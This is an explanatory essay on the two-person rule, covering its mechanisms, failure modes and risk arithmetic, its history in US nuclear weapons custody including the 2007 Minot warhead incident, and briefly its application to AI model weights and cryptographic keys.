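# The two-person rule, from nuclear weapons custody to the NSA after Snowden and access to AI model weights

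## What a two-person rule is and how it can fail

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before either can access or use something dangerous or secret, so that one person's malice or mistake is not enough to cause harm. Armed forces apply the rule to nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys, banks to vaults, and software companies to commands that could erase or copy their most valuable data. Security planners now want it for the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

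The best-known image of the rule is a missile crew turning two launch keys. The keys sit too far apart for one person to turn both, as the historian Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018). Much earlier, in 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people attend every opening and closing of a vault, according to Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. The committee worried about lawsuits more than theft. If a customer claimed that something had vanished from a safe-deposit box, the company wanted to be able to show that it had taken every practical precaution.

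The US Air Force calls the two-person rule the "two-person concept", accountants talk of segregation of duties, and cloud-computing firms sell "multi-party approval". These names cover three different mechanisms, which give different kinds of protection.

### Presence, approval and split secrets

The simplest form of the rule requires two people to be present. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's computer-security standards, defines *two-person control* in its public glossary as the continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people. An area that no one may enter or occupy alone is called a no-lone zone. The military version for cryptographic keys is called two-person integrity (TPI). The US Navy training text *Two-Person Integrity* also requires two combination locks on each storage container and forbids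 anyone from ever holding both combinations.

Dual authorization enforces the two-person rule in software. One person requests an action, and the system carries it out only after a second person approves it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, describes it as a mechanism that needs the approval of two authorized individuals before it executes. The approver can be in another city, so approval is much easier to arrange than having two people present. But the approver usually sees a description of the action rather than the action itself, and that description may be false.

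Pedersen describes one design that partly closes this gap. The computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), in which two administrators each make the same change on clones of one machine. The change takes effect only if the two results match. When the researchers asked test users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system, the users all chose different kinds and hid them in different places, so nothing matched and ISE-T caught every one. It would not have caught two administrators who had agreed on their back door beforehand.

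Under split knowledge, neither person has the dangerous capability until they combine what they hold. Cutting a code in half is a crude way to do this, because someone who holds three digits of a six-digit combination has only a thousand possibilities left to try instead of a million. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a scheme in which one person's share reveals nothing about the secret. For two people, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. The two points together determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through just one of them could cross the axis at any height. (The real scheme uses modular arithmetic so that every height stays equally likely.) Curves of higher degree extend the idea to groups, so that any k of n holders can rebuild the secret while k − 1 of them learn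 nothing about it.

The spare shares are useful because a secret split into exactly two halves is lost if either holder dies. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a recovery key with Shamir-style secret sharing, and at least five people holding shares must take part to use the key.

Organizations can combine the mechanisms. The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for two approvals on operations involving the most sensitive model weights and two people in the rooms that house the systems.

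### Being able to see that something is wrong

A two-person rule does little good if the second person cannot follow what the first is doing. The US Air Force's instruction on nuclear weapons safety and security, *DAFI 91-101* (2020), requires each member of a two-person team to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Each member must also be certified under a program that continuously evaluates people's reliability, know the safety and security requirements of the task, have completed the training, and be assigned to the task.

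A guard who watches a technician rewire a panel can swear that the technician never left the room and touched nothing else. But the guard doesn't know whether the wire went to the right terminal, so a dishonest technician can do the damage in plain view. Someone who watches a systems administrator type commands but doesn't understand them is in the same position. Team members who do detect a wrong procedure must take immediate steps to stop it and must report it.

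Pedersen treats this condition as a later development in the rule, because a 1979 report for the Naval Surface Weapons Center called for a two-man rule and did not mention it. One report is weak evidence for when the thinking changed, but the condition is firmly in place now, and several other Air Force provisions follow from the same idea. A violation occurs as soon as a person alone in a no-lone zone has had the time and physical closeness to tamper, whether or not anything happened. A member of a larger team may therefore use a lavatory inside the zone out of sight of the others, provided that it gives no access to a weapon. An unqualified visitor needs an escort of a full two-person team able to spot a wrong act. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team.

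The US Air Force has also adopted a slightly more modest aim for the two-person rule. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. By 2020 the aim was to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one, although the newer instruction's glossary still uses absolute terms.

Software versions of the two-person rule do not always include the detection condition. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* includes it, in nearly the same words as the Air Force, but the NIST catalogue entry, which is the one organizations implement, requires only two approvals. A company could meet that requirement with an approver who clicks "yes" on every request.

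### What the rule is meant to stop

The most obvious purpose of a two-person rule is to stop a lone insider from misusing legitimate access. Pedersen gives the example of Terry Childs, the network administrator who locked the City and County of San Francisco out of its network in 2008. Nobody else held the access keys, and Childs at first refused to give them up, even in jail.

An attacker can also force an insider to act. The two-person rule guards against this because one victim alone cannot give the attacker access. A consultant to American credit unions recommends that one employee enter the branch alone each morning while a second watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. If a robber seizes the first employee, that person cannot open the vault alone, and the second employee calls the police.

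The rule can also protect against a stolen account. Route Fifty's 2013 article *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* describes the rule as two people with separate sets of credentials. A thief who has taken over one set still lacks the other. A competent second person may also catch honest mistakes before they take effect. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh had such mistakes in mind as much as sabotage.

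People sometimes confuse the rule with two-factor authentication, which checks one person's identity twice, for example with a password and a code from a phone. Two-factor authentication gives good evidence that the person logging in owns the account. It doesn't stop a dishonest administrator, or an honest one whose family a gang is holding hostage, because both have the password and the phone. Both controls help against stolen accounts, and an organization needs both, because two approvals offer little protection if a thief can get into each approver's account by guessing a password.

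### Three ways to fail

A two-person rule can fail through collusion, when both people are willing to break it; through a failed check, when the second person is honest but does not notice, understand or object to what the first is doing; or through a bypass, when someone uses a route that the rule does not cover.

In the drug industry, thieves can bypass the two-person rule because it doesn't cover deliveries. According to Pedersen, manufacturers of opioids and similar medicines require two employees to enter the vault, weigh the active ingredient and move it around the plant together. A contract driver then takes the medicines to the pharmacies alone, and thieves rob the drivers.

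These failures fit into a short formula. Suppose that an insider makes an attempt. Let b be the chance that a bypass is open, in which case the insider takes it and succeeds. Otherwise, with chance 1 − b, the insider has to get past a partner. Let r be the chance that the partner colludes. If the partner is honest, which has chance 1 − r, let q be the chance that the partner fails to check. The chance that the attempt succeeds is then

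b + (1 − b)[r + (1 − r)q]

Suppose b = 0.1, r = 0.001 and q = 0.2. These values are illustrative, though there is evidence on q from cockpits and hospital wards. The chance that the partner is honest but fails to check is 0.999 × 0.2 = 0.1998, and adding the 0.001 chance of collusion gives 0.2008. Multiplying by 0.9, the chance that the rule isn't bypassed, gives 0.1807, and adding the 0.1 chance of a bypass gives 0.2807. An attempt that nothing else would have stopped therefore succeeds about 28% of the time under the rule.

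Collusion accounts for almost none of this total. Setting r to zero lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.2800, while halving q lowers it to 0.19 and halving b lowers it to 0.24. On these numbers, an organization would do better to train its checkers and look for unguarded routes than to focus on catching conspiring pairs. This result depends on r being tiny; at r = 0.1, the total rises to 0.35.

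The formula counts only attempts, so it understates the rule's value by leaving out people who never try because a partner will be watching, and later convictions based on a partner's testimony. It can also overstate that value by treating b as a constant, since an insider with months to look around will find gaps that an impulsive one misses.

### Who chooses the partner

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government computer-security guideline, bases the whole principle on the claim that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That claim is probably right, which would support making r so small, but it depends on how people become partners.

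If an organization has 1,000 staff and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal, the expected number of willing people is one. There are 499,500 possible pairs, each with a one in a million chance of both members being willing, so the expected number of willing pairs is about 0.5. The chance that the organization employs at least two willing people is about 26%, but it is protected because they are unlikely to meet at the right moment. If partners are assigned at random, a willing person is paired with another willing person about once in 1,000 times.

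If people pick their own partners and those willing to collude can recognize each other, an insider needs only one willing person among the other 999. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^999, or about 0.63. Using that value for r raises the insider's chance of success from 0.28 to about 0.74. Real conspirators have to approach colleagues and risk being reported, so 0.63 is a ceiling under these assumptions. Still, most of the protection against collusion comes from assigning partners, and an organization loses it if friends can sign up for the same shift.

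NIST accordingly advises organizations to consider rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Pedersen cites an International Atomic Energy Agency recommendation to switch partners to prevent complacency, which would make rotation a remedy for q as well as r. However, rotation also introduces an insider to more potential accomplices. Someone who works with 250 different partners in a year has a 22% chance of meeting at least one who is willing to collude. Rotation still helps because the insider doesn't know which partner is willing and has to ask. Organizations that can't tolerate even one corrupt pair need to involve more people. For some nuclear components, the US Air Force has procedures that deny any single two-person team the complete information or the complete launch function.

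This arithmetic rests on the weak assumption that each person's willingness is independent of the other's. Pedersen opens with two robberies that show why it is weak. In 1983 a gang broke into the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, poured a flammable liquid over the two guards who held the vault's keys and combinations, and left with three tons of gold. An insider had told them which two guards to threaten. In 2004 another gang took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast, both of whom had vault keys, and forced the officials to help steal £26.5 million. Once a gang has decided to coerce both key-holders, the second one's compliance is close to certain, rather than a 1 in 1,000 event.

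A two-person rule can also be defeated without violence, if one person steals or copies both keys. In 1855 a railway company shipping gold from London to Paris used safes with two locks, and kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Edward Ager, a career criminal, got a wax impression of the London key from a contact inside the company. He also made one of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard, and could then open both locks himself.

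Less dramatic links between partners also raise q. Two colleagues may share a grievance or a recruiter, and a junior partner may be reluctant to challenge a senior one. A patient insider would want to be in such a pair.

### What it costs

The most visible cost is a second salary, or at least a second person's hours. Route Fifty called the rule expensive in manpower and not foolproof, but quoted a corporate security chief who considered it one of the better solutions. The detection condition raises this cost because the second person must be a qualified colleague, whose own work stops in the meantime. Work is delayed whenever the partner is asleep, ill or busy. Organizations must also pay for extra locks and safes, or for approval software and someone to maintain it.

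Delay in an emergency is the hardest drawback to plan for. NIST warns organizations to consider it wherever public or environmental safety may require an immediate response, and its catalogue separately lists emergency overrides that leave an audit record. The Air Force permits a departure from the rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to a weapon's security, and specifies that war-plan exercises do not count. Such exceptions are sensible, but each one increases b, because an insider who can stage an emergency or wait for one can bypass the partner.

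## American nuclear weapons and missile crews

Until the mid-1950s, crews usually stored the nuclear core of an American atomic bomb apart from the rest of the weapon and inserted it shortly before use. A saboteur alone in a bunker might set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. The "sealed-pit" weapons that followed had the nuclear material built in, and the armed forces began to keep many of them on alert, ready for use within minutes.

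In early 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation as negligible, according to declassified papers released by the National Security Archive, a research institute. The Air Force's own safety reviewers were more concerned. Stevens (2001), an engineer who was there, describes their January 1958 study of a missile warhead in his history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. The reviewers wrote that anyone who knew the circuits could detonate the warhead at full power with a little equipment and time, and that the same was true of every other warhead they had examined. They were relying mainly on physical security to prevent this, but guards and fences do little to stop someone who works inside the fence.

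### Iklé's study and the date of the rule

Fred Iklé, a researcher at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, examined the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation in a memorandum of 15 October 1958. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, call it a key document in the history of nuclear safety. They say it proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that keep a weapon from firing in the wrong circumstances. They don't mention a two-person rule, but Iklé did in a later recollection, which Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces. He wrote that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon, and that the study recommended coded locks and always having two people in charge of critical controls.

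Iklé also recalled that General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out all its recommendations. This is a participant's anecdote from decades later, and it can't be entirely right, because Air Force generals were among the many senior officers who opposed coded locks, and the locks arrived only after President Kennedy ordered them in 1962. LeMay may well have ordered people to work in pairs, which needed no new hardware.

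Iklé was probably not the only source of the idea. Stevens traces both the two-man rule and the screening of nuclear personnel to an Air Force safety study group of 1957–58. One of its members, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, realized that hardware alone could not make the weapons safe enough, so the safety system had to include the discipline and behavior of the people handling them. Stevens credits Iklé's memorandum with helping turn screening into a formal program, and with perhaps the first description of a lock sealed inside a warhead.

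The Air Force has since dated the birth of the rule to 1962. Several earlier documents contradict this:

- In 1959, according to Stevens, Strategic Air Command began fitting its bombers with an extra switch, mounted away from the main arming control, so that a second crew member had to affirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb.
- In February 1961 a congressional committee discussed the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, which already had a two-person rule for their launch keys. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes from the session.
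- In October 1961 Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) listed "the two-man rule (no single individual allowed access to a weapon)" among techniques that the armed forces had already developed.

The National Security Archive (2022) says the Sandia report recommended the rule, which would make the rule sound newer than it was. Sandia's recommendations were for other measures, mainly coded controls and resistance to tampering. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the rule's introduction to the late 1950s, which fits the documents better than 1962. The 1962 date may refer to a particular regulation, or someone may have confused the rule with the locks.

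Another story credits Kennedy with the rule, tracing it to an incident during his visit to an Army base in 1963. A former member of a nuclear control team in West Germany recounts it in *It Takes Two People to Launch a Nuclear Weapon. With One Exception* (2022), having heard it from a lieutenant colonel at an orientation briefing. The writer considers the story likely apocryphal, and it can't explain the rule's origin because the rule already existed before 1963.

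The services' arrangements differed. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Stevens, the Navy insisted for years on weapons that would not work without a removable component, which the local commander held until a decision to fire. This amounts to a two-person rule enforced by hardware, because whoever has the weapon still needs the person with the component. The method was too slow for submarine-launched ballistic missiles, so the Navy had to protect those in other ways.

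### What the early rule was good for

Sandia's engineers sorted nuclear hazards into four groups: spontaneous equipment faults, faults caused by the environment (such as a fire or a crash), accidental human acts, and deliberate unauthorized acts. They listed the two-man rule as a safeguard against accidental acts. They wrote that the same safeguards also applied to deliberate acts, but were not necessarily as effective when a person or group wanted the weapon to go off.

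This doubt was reasonable. If someone plugs a cable into the wrong socket by mistake, an honest partner can point it out and they will welcome the correction. But someone who wants a detonation can lie about the cable, wait until the partner is looking elsewhere, or attack the partner. Representative Chet Holifield raised the last possibility at the 1961 session on Jupiter missiles. An American officer held one of the keys, and Holifield objected that the Italians had only to hit the officer with a blackjack to get it. He was right that someone could have the key without the officer's consent. Still, an assault takes time, makes noise and may leave a witness, so the rule made an attempt harder.

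*Nuclear Armament*, Ray's history of the nuclear weapons of the Air Force's Air Defense Command, attributes over half of accidents to human error. The command also worried about saboteurs and "persons of unbalanced mentality". Ray lists a "buddy system" among the measures the command took to tighten its nuclear control.

Another of Sandia's recommendations was in tension with the two-person rule. Stevens had noticed that military manuals and training courses explained the weapons so thoroughly that a malicious reader could learn how to detonate one. Sandia proposed restricting the information because crews in the field now replaced whole components instead of repairing them. But a partner has to understand a task to spot a wrong act, and that same knowledge would make the partner a more capable saboteur. The usual compromise is to teach people their own tasks in detail but little about how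 the weapon works inside. A partner trained this way can recognize a departure from the checklist, but might miss sabotage cleverly disguised as part of the job.

### Pairs on the ground

Most nuclear personnel deal with the two-person rule through the no-lone zone. An aircraft on alert sits inside one whose boundary is marked on the ground. Maintenance teams and the people who move weapons or open the bunkers enter in pairs. Some containers have two locks, and a different person or team holds the combination to each.

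James Bond Sr., a veteran of Strategic Air Command, recited the command's policy from memory in *James F. Bond Sr. Interview* (2005). The policy required at least two authorized people, "each capable of detecting incorrect procedures", with any weapon or nuclear component that was not in secure storage. Bond's version suggests that the detection requirement may be older than Pedersen thought, though after so many years he could have mixed old wording with new.

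### How a Minuteman crew launches

Minuteman missiles, which entered service in 1962, posed a different problem because their crews are miles away from them. Two officers in an underground launch center control ten missiles, and five centers make up a squadron of fifty. Papers in the *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) show that engineers were studying protection against inadvertent and unauthorized launch in August 1961, before the first missile went on alert.

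A launch order arrives as a coded message, and both officers decode it and compare their results. They then open a safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one, so neither can open the safe alone. The safe holds the launch keys and sealed codes for checking that the order is authentic. If the codes match, the officers set up the launch, and each inserts a key in a separate switch. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, and the officers must turn the keys at nearly the same time.

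Even then, the missiles do not normally launch at once. The crew's action counts as one vote, and an immediate launch needs a second vote from another launch center in the squadron, so an unauthorized one would take four officers. If only one center votes, a timer starts, and the other centers can cancel the launch before the timer runs out. The designers included the timer so that the surviving crew could retaliate if an enemy attack destroyed every center but one. This exception to the four-person requirement is safe in peacetime only as long as other crews are awake and able to respond.

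The second center also protects against a weakness in the two-key system. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who interviewed missile crews in the 1970s, heard that one officer could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string if the other was dead or disabled. This anecdote shows what crews believed, and nobody is known to have tried it in earnest. If it was true, one violent officer could have cast one launch vote, but the other centers would still have had a chance to cancel it.

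The two officers don't watch each other all the time. During a 24-hour shift, one may sleep as long as the blast door to the capsule is shut. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught officers leaving the door open while a partner slept. The locks and keys still required two people, but an intruder would have faced only one officer who was awake.

The two-person rule at the launch controls does not help if one person can launch a missile without the keys. The National Security Archive recounts such a case from Stevens's history, involving the Polaris A-3, a submarine-launched missile. A safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause the missile to launch by tampering with the metal shields around certain circuits. The Navy proposed a fix, but officials at the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon judged it inadequate, and the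 Navy eventually had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars.

### Locks with split codes

The coded locks that Iklé recommended became known as permissive action links. Each lock is built into the weapon and interrupts a critical circuit until someone enters the right code. The first ones went on American weapons in Europe, where the worry was that allied troops, or whoever overran them, might seize a complete bomb.

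With an early version, a team of two connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and turned the decoder's knobs to enter a four-digit code. Each person knew two of the digits. A small motor-driven mechanism inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

This is the crude form of split knowledge. A member of the team had only 100 codes left to try, and could have tried them all if left alone with the weapon and the decoder for some hours. The code therefore gave little protection against the team's own members without a no-lone zone around the weapon. Later locks use longer codes and disable themselves after a few wrong entries.

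The locks also allow the second person to be somewhere else. If a distant headquarters keeps the code and sends it only with an authorized order, the people holding the weapon cannot use it by themselves, even if they all agree to. Pairing guards at the site can't protect against everyone there acting together. But Sandia warned that a command system must not give an enemy the means to disable a large part of the American arsenal. The services also objected, because they feared that a weapon would fail to unlock when they needed it.

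Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the missiles' unlock code had been set to eight zeros for years, and that crews had to confirm this setting as part of their checklist. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock did nothing in those years to stop a crew from launching without authorization, and preventing such a launch depended much more on the two-person rule than the public supposed.

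### Screening both partners

Everyone who works with nuclear weapons must be certified under what is now the Personnel Reliability Program. Before certifying someone, the services review their medical and psychological history, drug and alcohol use, conduct at work and personal circumstances such as debt. The evaluation continues for as long as the person stays in the job. Commanders can suspend or remove people whose reliability comes into doubt, and members of the program must report their own problems and those they see in colleagues.

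Screening and pairing make up for each other's weaknesses. Screening misses people who hide their intentions, and it can't predict that a reliable officer's marriage will collapse. A partner can then stop the officer or, more often, notice that something is wrong and tell the commander. Pairing depends on partners who are sober, honest and awake, which screening makes more likely.

Screening also reduces risk by a larger factor when people work in pairs. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in 1,000 candidates would be willing to misuse a weapon and that screening removes nine out of ten of them. The chance that a lone custodian is willing falls tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the Air Force assigns partners at random, the chance that both are willing falls a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 100 million. The calculation for pairs again assumes that one partner's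 willingness is independent of the other's.

A scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana showed how badly that assumption can fail. In 2014 the Air Force found that launch officers there had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It implicated more than ninety officers, about half of the base's launch officers. All held certifications, and many must have known what their partners were doing. An officer who would tolerate cheating on a test would almost certainly report an attempt at an unauthorized missile launch. But the chance that a partner will collude depends on what the partner is asked to tolerate, and for a small violation that everyone regards as normal, it may be close to one half.

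### The president and Major Hering

The two-person rule applies to the people who carry out a nuclear order, but the president alone has the authority to give one. A study of presidents' experience with this authority (Republic of Agora, 2025) cites a 2023 poll in which a majority of Americans were concerned that the president holds it alone. Majorities also wanted military leaders and Congress to have a larger role in the decision.

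A president who decides to use nuclear weapons confirms his or her identity to a military command center with a code from a card. Officers there check the code and send the order to the crews. The president may consult the secretary of defense and the generals, but doesn't need their agreement. Everyone further down the chain of command verifies that the order is authentic, but nobody is assigned to judge whether it is wise.

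In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked an instructor how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know this, and Hering replied that, as a human being, he did. In 1975 a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his Air Force career ended.

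Hering's question was a good one, and it followed from his training. The Air Force was teaching him that no officer, however well screened, should have sole control over a nuclear weapon, because anyone may become unstable. But the president does not go through the Personnel Reliability Program, and no second person has to agree to the president's order to launch. From the Air Force's point of view, an officer who keeps the right to judge the president's sanity might refuse a proper order. If enough crews did, an enemy could doubt that the United States would retaliate, which would weaken deterrence.

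The usual defense of sole authority is that there may be too little time to get a second person's approval. Missiles from a submarine could reach Washington in perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, and the second person might be dead, out of contact or undecided. This argument is strong when an attack is already under way, but much weaker when the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, since there may then be hours or days to find another official. In 2018 the law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed that, for first use, the secretary of defense certify that the order was authentic and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Critics reply that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. That weakens the check, but a president in a sudden rage would still have to persuade both officials or replace them.

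Military officers may refuse an illegal order, as retired General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2017. This safeguard is uncertain because launch crews have a few minutes and very little information, and they are trained to carry out an order once they have authenticated it.

The president has also not always had sole authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive describes secret instructions from the Eisenhower years that let senior commanders use them if an attack had killed the president or cut off contact with him. Later presidents changed these instructions, but some version stayed in force for years.

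### Aircraft with one seat

Strategic Air Command could divide the release of a bomb between two members of a bomber's crew, but this was impossible in a single-seat fighter. The F-106 interceptor, for example, carried one pilot and, in Ray's account, a nuclear rocket that could destroy anything within about a mile of where it exploded.

The Air Force applied the rule to such aircraft until the national command authority released the weapon for use, as Ed Rasimus, a former fighter pilot, explained in an internet discussion, *Two man principle* (1999). Until then, two people had to cross the red line around a loaded aircraft together, so the pilot went in with the crew chief. This is one pilot's recollection, but it fits the rule's general purpose of protecting custody of the weapon.

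After takeoff, the pilot of a single-seat aircraft was alone with the nuclear weapon. Sandia suggested in 1961 that adding a coded control to a single-manned system might restore the intent of the two-man concept. The pilot would need a code from a second person, who could be at a headquarters hundreds of miles away. That person could withhold consent but couldn't see what the pilot did after receiving it. Approval by software has the same limitation.

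### Six warheads fly to Louisiana

The best-documented failure of American nuclear custody in recent decades was accidental. In August 2007 the Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana for retirement. A B-52 bomber carried twelve at a time, six on a pylon under each wing. Before a missile left its bunker, crews were supposed to replace the nuclear warhead with a dummy.

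On the morning of 29 August, one of the two pylons selected for that day's flight still had its nuclear warheads. Planners had changed which missiles were to go and updated the official movement plan, but the crews in the storage area were working from an informal schedule that showed the old selection.

What followed, according to the Air Force's investigation and later accounts of it, was a series of missed checks:

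- A crew in the bunker began to inspect the missiles, but did not complete the check on the nuclear pylon.
- The crew that came to tow the pylons away arrived early and hooked them up without inspecting the missiles or making sure that anyone else had.
- The munitions control center did not look up the status of the pylon, and approved it for loading at about 9:25 a.m.
- The crew that attached the pylons to the aircraft spent about eight hours on the job and did not find the error.
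- The next morning the bomber's radar navigator carefully examined the six missiles under the right wing, which all had dummies, and did not examine the six under the left. The navigator then signed for twelve unarmed missiles.

The bomber had stood at Minot for about fifteen hours without the guard that nuclear weapons require. It took off at 8:40 a.m. on 30 August and landed at Barksdale at 11:23, where it stood for another nine hours without that guard. When a crew came to unload it at about 8:30 p.m., one member noticed something odd about some of the missiles. By 10 p.m. a supervisor had confirmed that they were nuclear. The warheads had been out of their bunker for about 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had reported them missing.

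In this report's terms, this was primarily a failed check. Everyone involved was honest, and crews of several people handled the missiles at most stages. If each of five checks had independently missed the warheads one time in ten, all five would have missed them once in 100,000 flights. But the checks weren't independent, because people at the start relied on the same wrong schedule and each crew after them assumed that an earlier one had looked. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding safeguards can make people less careful because they assume others have checked.

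After the failed check, nobody applied the two-person rule to the missiles, because everyone believed they were carrying dummies. A no-lone zone exists only around something that people know to be a nuclear weapon. For the 24 hours or so that the aircraft stood parked, someone with ordinary access to the flight line might have been alone beside six warheads. Being alone with them would have been a violation in itself, although no evidence has emerged that anybody tampered with them. An insider who could get a real weapon recorded as a dummy would escape the rule without having to deceive or recruit a partner, so the custody records need protection as strict as the bunker's.

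Major General Richard Newton announced in October 2007 that Air Force investigators blamed declining adherence to weapons-handling standards at the two bases. The Air Force relieved three colonels of command, and 65 airmen lost their certification under the Personnel Reliability Program. A Defense Science Board task force under retired General Larry Welch also examined higher levels of command. It reported in February 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had been declining for more than a decade, and that senior leaders had not realized how much. In June 2008 the secretary of the Air Force and its chief of staff both resigned under pressure, after a separate inquiry into the mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan.

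Welch's explanation is more useful than carelessness alone. The written procedures were adequate, and following any one of them properly would have stopped the flight, but people had replaced them with informal habits that saved time and nearly always worked. In these crews' experience, a pylon labeled as carrying dummies had presumably always carried dummies. That makes any checker's job hard, because after years of correct labels people come to think that looking is a waste of time.

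### What the rule costs the Air Force

No public budget lists the cost of the two-person rule, but Minuteman staffing allows a rough estimate. The Air Force has 45 launch centers, each staffed by two officers at all hours. An officer typically serves about eight 24-hour shifts a month, so it takes 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 officers to keep one seat filled, and about 170 to fill the second seat in all 45 centers. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, those officers cost around $25 million a year, before training, leave and support staff. This is an upper estimate of the rule's cost, because a lone officer would have to sleep during a 24-hour shift, so the Air Force would probably want two even without the rule.

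Maintenance and security crews are a larger group, but the hours the two-person rule adds can't be separated from the rest of their work. Many jobs on a nuclear weapon would need two people to lift or steady something even without the rule.

Pentagon figures compiled by the physician Herbert Abrams show that the services removed between 2.5 and 5 percent of certified personnel from the program every year from 1975 to 1990. The program covered around 100,000 people for much of that time, so the services removed several thousand people a year and needed a trained replacement for each. Many of the removals were for drug and alcohol abuse. The figures can be read as evidence that screening caught many unreliable people, but also that many people who became unreliable kept working with nuclear weapons until someone noticed.

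Even people who pass the program's screening can be temporarily suspended from nuclear duty after a visit to a doctor or a new prescription, which gives them a reason to avoid doctors or keep quiet. Pentagon reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014 criticized the paperwork and the culture of constant inspection, and the Defense Department then simplified parts of the program. The cheating at Malmstrom came out of the same culture. Officers needed 90 percent to pass the monthly tests, but many believed that anything short of a perfect score would damage their careers.

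### What a clean record can show

There has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver) and *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) both start from this fact and consider it alongside the many accidents and close calls. The record supports a weaker conclusion than that the two-person rule has succeeded.

Zero events over a limited period don't imply zero risk. The statistician Albert Madansky worked on this problem for Iklé's 1958 study, when the record was only thirteen years long. By a standard rule of thumb, if nothing has happened in N years, the yearly risk is below 3/N with about 95 percent confidence. For the 68 years since the study, that gives an upper limit of 4.4 percent a year. Even a constant risk of 1 percent a year, which most people would find unacceptable for a nuclear detonation, would have had about an even chance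 of producing the same clean record, since 0.99^68 is about 0.5.

It is even harder to say how much of the credit belongs to pairing. Suppose three people made a serious attempt in all those years, and locks and other hardware alone had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. Without a two-person rule, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9³, or 73 percent. If a rule let through 28 percent of attempts, as in the earlier worked example, and failed independently of the hardware, each attempt would have a 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.028 chance of success, and the chance of a clean record would rise to 0.972³, or 92 percent. The clean record would then be only about 1.26 times as likely with the rule as without it, which is very weak evidence that the rule works. If nobody ever made a serious attempt, the record contains no evidence about whether the rule could stop one, although the rule may have been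 part of the reason nobody tried.

Luck prevented some nuclear disasters that the two-person rule could not have. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, when no second person could have intervened. According to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive, it did not detonate because a single switch was in the safe position.

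A count of how often partners stopped a wrong act, or noticed one too late, would be better evidence. The services record violations and incidents but have published too little about them for anyone to calculate a rate. The public record shows that the rule, the locks and the screening have together been enough so far, and that the people working under them have at times been careless with all three. A senior American weapons-safety official, quoted by the National Security Archive, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

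## Cryptographic keys after the Walker spy ring

An inventory will eventually reveal that a warhead has been stolen, but it can't reveal that someone has photographed a cryptographic key, because the key is still in the safe. The US Navy learned how much this matters in May 1985, when the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired warrant officer who had been selling its keys to the Soviet Union for more than seventeen years.

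A cipher machine scrambles a message using secret settings, called the key, that the sender and receiver share. The cards, tapes and printed lists that carry the key are called keying material. For most of the Cold War, the National Security Agency (NSA) produced keying material on paper, and the armed forces delivered it to every ship and base that needed it. Operators typically changed the key once a day.

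An enemy with an identical cipher machine can read nothing without the right key. *History TSEC KL 7* (Rijmenants, 2025) describes an American cipher machine of 1953 that was designed to stay secure even if its technical details leaked. This didn't help when two American warrant officers, Walker and the Army's Joseph Helmich, independently sold the Soviets both the design and the key lists in the 1960s. Helmich wasn't arrested until 1981.

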